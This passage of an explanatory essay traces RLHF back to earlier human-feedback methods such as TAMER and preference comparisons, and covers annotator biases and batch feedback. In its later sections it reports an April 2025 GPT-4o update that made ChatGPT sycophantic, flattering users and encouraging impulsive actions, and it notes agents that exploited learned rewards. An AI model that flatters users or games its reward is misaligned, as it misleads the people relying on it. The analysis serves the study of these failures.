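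They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reviews labelled positive that are positive with the share of positive reviews that the classifier finds. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used to gather feedback, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the 2,500 unseen reviews. The fall was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the feedback made no difference on unseen reviews. Participants still had good reason to think they were making progress.

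This happens because removing a word changes the classifier's prediction on only a few of the 100 reviews, and some of those changes are improvements only by chance. A participant who keeps only the removals that raise the score accumulates these chance improvements. After 56 decisions, the participant has helped overfit the classifier to those 100 reviews. It fits them better than before, but the chance improvements don't carry over to new reviews.

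Participants, however, gave more weight to how emotional a word sounded than to the score, and only about half of the words they removed were ones the score suggested removing. Wu and colleagues therefore simulated users who followed the score, the emotional strength of the words, or a mixture of the two, in 97,200 runs across three sets of texts and three learning algorithms. None of these rules improved performance on average. Choosing words helped slightly when the classifier had only 500 examples for training and feedback together, and hurt slightly when it had 5,000. A person's general knowledge of language is presumably more useful when the classifier has seen little text.

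This is good evidence against one kind of input, but it doesn't show that fast feedback is harmful in general. The experiment had no group with slower feedback, and participants couldn't look through the classifier's errors or choose which words to consider. Wu and colleagues say they are not dismissing interactive machine learning, but they suggest that users' time may be better spent on labelling. A new label adds information about the task, while deleting a word only changes how the classifier uses the examples it already has.

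But the Crayons test showed that labelling doesn't remove the problem altogether. The remedy in both cases is to check the result occasionally on examples that weren't used in the corrections.

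## From human reward to RLHF: what was inherited, repeated or lost

### A model of the teacher

Sophie used its teacher's rewards directly in Q-learning. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the agent instead learns a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the reward the teacher would give for action a in state s, and it takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

In the Tetris version, the agent describes each possible move by the changes x₁, x₂ and so on that it would make to a set of features of the board. Ĥ is a weighted sum of these changes. When the teacher gives a reward h, the agent compares it with the prediction and adjusts each weight:

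wᵢ ← wᵢ + α (h − Ĥ) xᵢ

Suppose the agent predicted a reward of 0.2 for a move and the teacher gives 1. The error is 0.8, so the agent adjusts its weights to raise that prediction, and it will rate similar moves more highly. If the teacher gives no feedback, the agent leaves its weights unchanged, because the teacher may have looked away or may be satisfied.

A TAMER agent ignores later rewards. Knox and Stone assumed that a teacher who praises a move has already considered where it leads, so the agent doesn't need to work that out. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they describe the teacher's reward as a direct label on behaviour, which makes fitting Ĥ ordinary supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). If the teacher rewards only immediate outcomes, the assumption fails and TAMER learns a bad policy (a rule for choosing actions), as *Convergence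 of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out.

With a human teacher, the Tetris agent cleared well over 50 lines by its third game (the average was 65.89). The best of four methods that learned without a teacher cleared about 5 at that stage. The teacher sped up early learning, but three of the four methods eventually cleared far more lines than the taught agent, and one reached 586,103 after 3,000 games.

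### Choosing between two clips

TAMER needs a teacher who watches the agent as it learns. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents that need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Like TAMER, their method fits a model of human judgements, but it uses comparisons instead of scores. An annotator watches two one- to two-second clips of the agent and picks the better one. Supervised learning fits the reward model to these choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and annotators receive new clips as the agent improves.

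The reward model gives every step a score, and R(A) is the total for clip A. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If A's scores total 2 and B's total 1, the probability that an annotator chooses A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, a task with no obvious reward function to program.

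Comparisons also change the effect of positive bias. Suppose the reward for every step is too high by a constant c. A clip of n steps gains nc, so if both clips have n steps, R(B) − R(A) and the predicted probability do not change. If A has 25 steps and B has 20, A gains 5c more than B. With c = 0.1, A's lead in the example above grows from 1 to 1.5, and the predicted probability rises from 73 to 82 per cent.

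An annotator who compares clips of equal length can't give more praise than criticism overall, because they have to choose one clip even if they would have praised both. Knox and Stone also worried about teachers' standards, which they expected to rise as the agent improved. Comparisons should help with this problem too, because a stricter annotator may think less of both clips and still prefer the same one.

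Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the comparisons, so they can't determine what the constant should be. But the constant matters whenever the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. If every step scores an extra +1, the agent gains by putting off the end, much as it does with a positive circuit. If every step scores an extra −1, it gains by ending early, whether or not it has done the task. The programmer therefore has to choose the constant instead of the teacher. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed variable-length episodes, because an ending can give away information about the task, such as that a robot shouldn't fall over. When all episodes are the same length, a constant also adds the same total whatever the agent does.

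*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Annotators then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for training a reward model with the formula above. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from the imitation model. Annotators preferred the resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's, even when the original was more than 100 times larger.

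In this procedure, each answer gets one score regardless of length, and the episode then ends. Adding a constant raises every answer's score by the same amount, so it does not favor longer answers.

A preference for one answer over the other doesn't cancel in this way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that length explained about a third of its larger model's improvement over imitation alone. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more. But if annotators like length for its own sake, the reward model learns that preference too.

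### How far TAMER was a precursor

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls TAMER one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF. Both fit a model to human judgements and use its predictions to choose behaviour. However, the citations support only a weak historical connection between the two.

Christiano and colleagues cite three works by Knox, two of them with Stone, and acknowledge that TAMER also learns a reward function, but they call its algorithms less similar to their own. They write that their method follows "the same basic approach" as that of Akrour and colleagues, whose agents learned from people's preferences between whole attempts at a task. They credit their way of asking people to compare clips to Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012). The formula that relates these comparisons to rewards comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians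 Bradley and Terry, and Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings used to predict chess results.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) cites "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) as a source of its method, and Christiano and Leike worked on both papers. The 2022 paper cites the 2017 one in place of earlier work by Knox, Thomaz, Amershi, Akrour and Wilson, none of whom appear in its reference list.

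*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) likewise traces modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. It lists TAMER separately, among early methods that learned directly from human rewards. Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the survey, helped to develop preference-based reinforcement learning, so he has a stake in this history. However, the survey's account agrees with what Christiano and colleagues wrote about their own sources.

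The evidence that RLHF grew out of studies of how people teach is even weaker. The 2017 paper cites no work by Thomaz, Amershi or Fails. The fields had some contact, since Leike had co-written a paper for a 2016 workshop called Future of Interactive Learning Machines, and a missing citation doesn't prove that nobody knew the work. But without other evidence, any claim that RLHF came from these studies would be a guess.

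Christiano and colleagues seem to have rediscovered on their own one of the tradition's main ideas, that new data should address the learner's current weaknesses. When they collected every comparison at the start of training, the agents did poorly because the reward model had not been trained on the situations the agents later reached. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback needs to be "intertwined" with learning. However, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in this test, so the test shows the value of fresh data but can't show what a person gains from watching the learner change.

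Other parallels may be only resemblances. For example, Knox and Stone made their maze task continuous, and Christiano and colleagues removed episode endings, but for different reasons.

Knox brought one of TAMER's ideas into RLHF, but only after 2017. The idea was that a person's judgement of an action already takes its consequences into account. The usual RLHF formula assumes instead that people judge a clip by the reward collected during it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which Knox co-wrote, proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Suppose every step earns a reward of −1, and one two-step clip heads towards the goal while the other heads away. Both total −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split, whereas the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip. Regret predicted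 people's choices better than total reward did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) then examined what happens when an algorithm wrongly treats such judgements as ordinary reward.

### Annotators and users as teachers

Thomaz and Breazeal had found the same mismatch between what people mean and what the algorithm assumes with Sophie, and changed the learner to address it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to bring people's choices closer to the algorithm's assumptions. Participants learned a delivery game in which each move cost a point, a coin earned one and the destination earned 50. They then chose between pairs of routes. In one experiment, ten people were trained to judge routes by total points, ten were trained to judge them by regret, and ten had no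 such training.

Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model significantly better. Training in regret also led to better reward models. Training people to add up points led to comparatively poor reward models, even though their choices now fitted the usual formula, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a good reward model. This may be because the points in a short clip show too little about where a route leads.

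The effect of regret training disappeared when participants had to learn a second game before making their choices, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question was easier, but it had significant effects only for some preference models and settings. All the participants knew the game's true scoring, whereas nobody can give a language model's annotators the correct score for a good answer. The difference between the two preference models currently matters less for language models, because most RLHF treats an answer as a single decision, but it would matter more in training on long tasks.

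People giving feedback still seem to try to teach even when they can't see the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which annotators often changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgement to instil a norm they thought the system should have. This fits Ho and colleagues' view that people use feedback to communicate. An annotator's choice may therefore not reveal which answer that person would prefer to receive.

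Unlike Crayons, RLHF has to combine the judgements of many people. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a long one. The formula gives the short answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a model that only maximises the score gives everybody the short answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons don't yield a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on whom the developer samples and how the method combines their choices. The formula also can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It is still the standard assumption, according to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), and a newer method called DPO relies on it even without a separate reward model.

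In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

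Thumbs-up ratings do harm when agreeable answers get more approval than better ones. This differs from positive bias, because a user who gives every answer a thumbs-up adds the same amount to all of them and favours none.

The closer parallel is with TAMER's assumption that the teacher has thought ahead. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who approves of a comforting reply may not have considered the effect of months of such replies. Ryan Lowe, one of the team leads on the 2022 paper, called the use of thumbs-up data "risky" in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its account gives no separate result for the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

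### What annotators no longer see

Sophie's teachers stopped clicking on objects when they noticed that it had no effect. Annotators get no such warning if an algorithm misinterprets their ratings. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only such text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested letting any annotator stop the process. A person teaching an agent directly would probably have noticed within minutes that punishment was having the opposite effect.

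Updating the model quickly also doesn't make annotators care about the result as a teacher would. In the same project, annotators judged fresh output from the current model while it trained. They strongly preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, although the researchers had wanted the model to paraphrase. The researchers suspected that some annotators mainly checked for copying because it was quick. Fiebrink's cellist had to play with the result, so such a shortcut would not have helped her.

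There is still a good case for separating annotators from training. The 2019 team got better summaries when they collected judgements continuously than when they collected them all in advance. Annotators preferred the summaries from continuous collection in about 65 per cent of comparisons, though the method made no difference on two simpler tasks. The team nevertheless decided to abandon continuous collection, because a bug in any part of the system broke the whole training run, and by the time they identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work. They proposed collecting judgements in batches instead, using output from the updated model for each new batch.

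Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting feedback in batches and reported that annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent among the researchers themselves. They also trained annotators more closely and answered their questions in a chat room, so this agreement can't all be attributed to the use of batches.

Batches also make very large projects practical. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which no single teacher could do. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it essential that the person needn't be present all the time. Annotators who don't see a score after each judgement also can't chase chance improvements in it, as Wu and colleagues' participants might have done.

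These are strong reasons not to update a large model after every judgement, but weaker reasons never to show annotators how their judgements affected it. A developer could show them how the model changed between batches and ask whether that was what they meant, without much harm to quality control. Ouyang and colleagues suggest letting annotators edit or criticise answers as well as choose between them, and describe designing such interfaces as an interesting problem for human-computer interaction.

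In practice, researchers have taken over much of the teacher's role. They write the instructions, try out the trained model and decide what to collect next. They can make the same mistakes as other teachers, but using a model can also teach them things that its scores don't show, as it did the cellist. When OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the evaluations and the trial, later called that the wrong decision, and promised to give interactive testing more weight.
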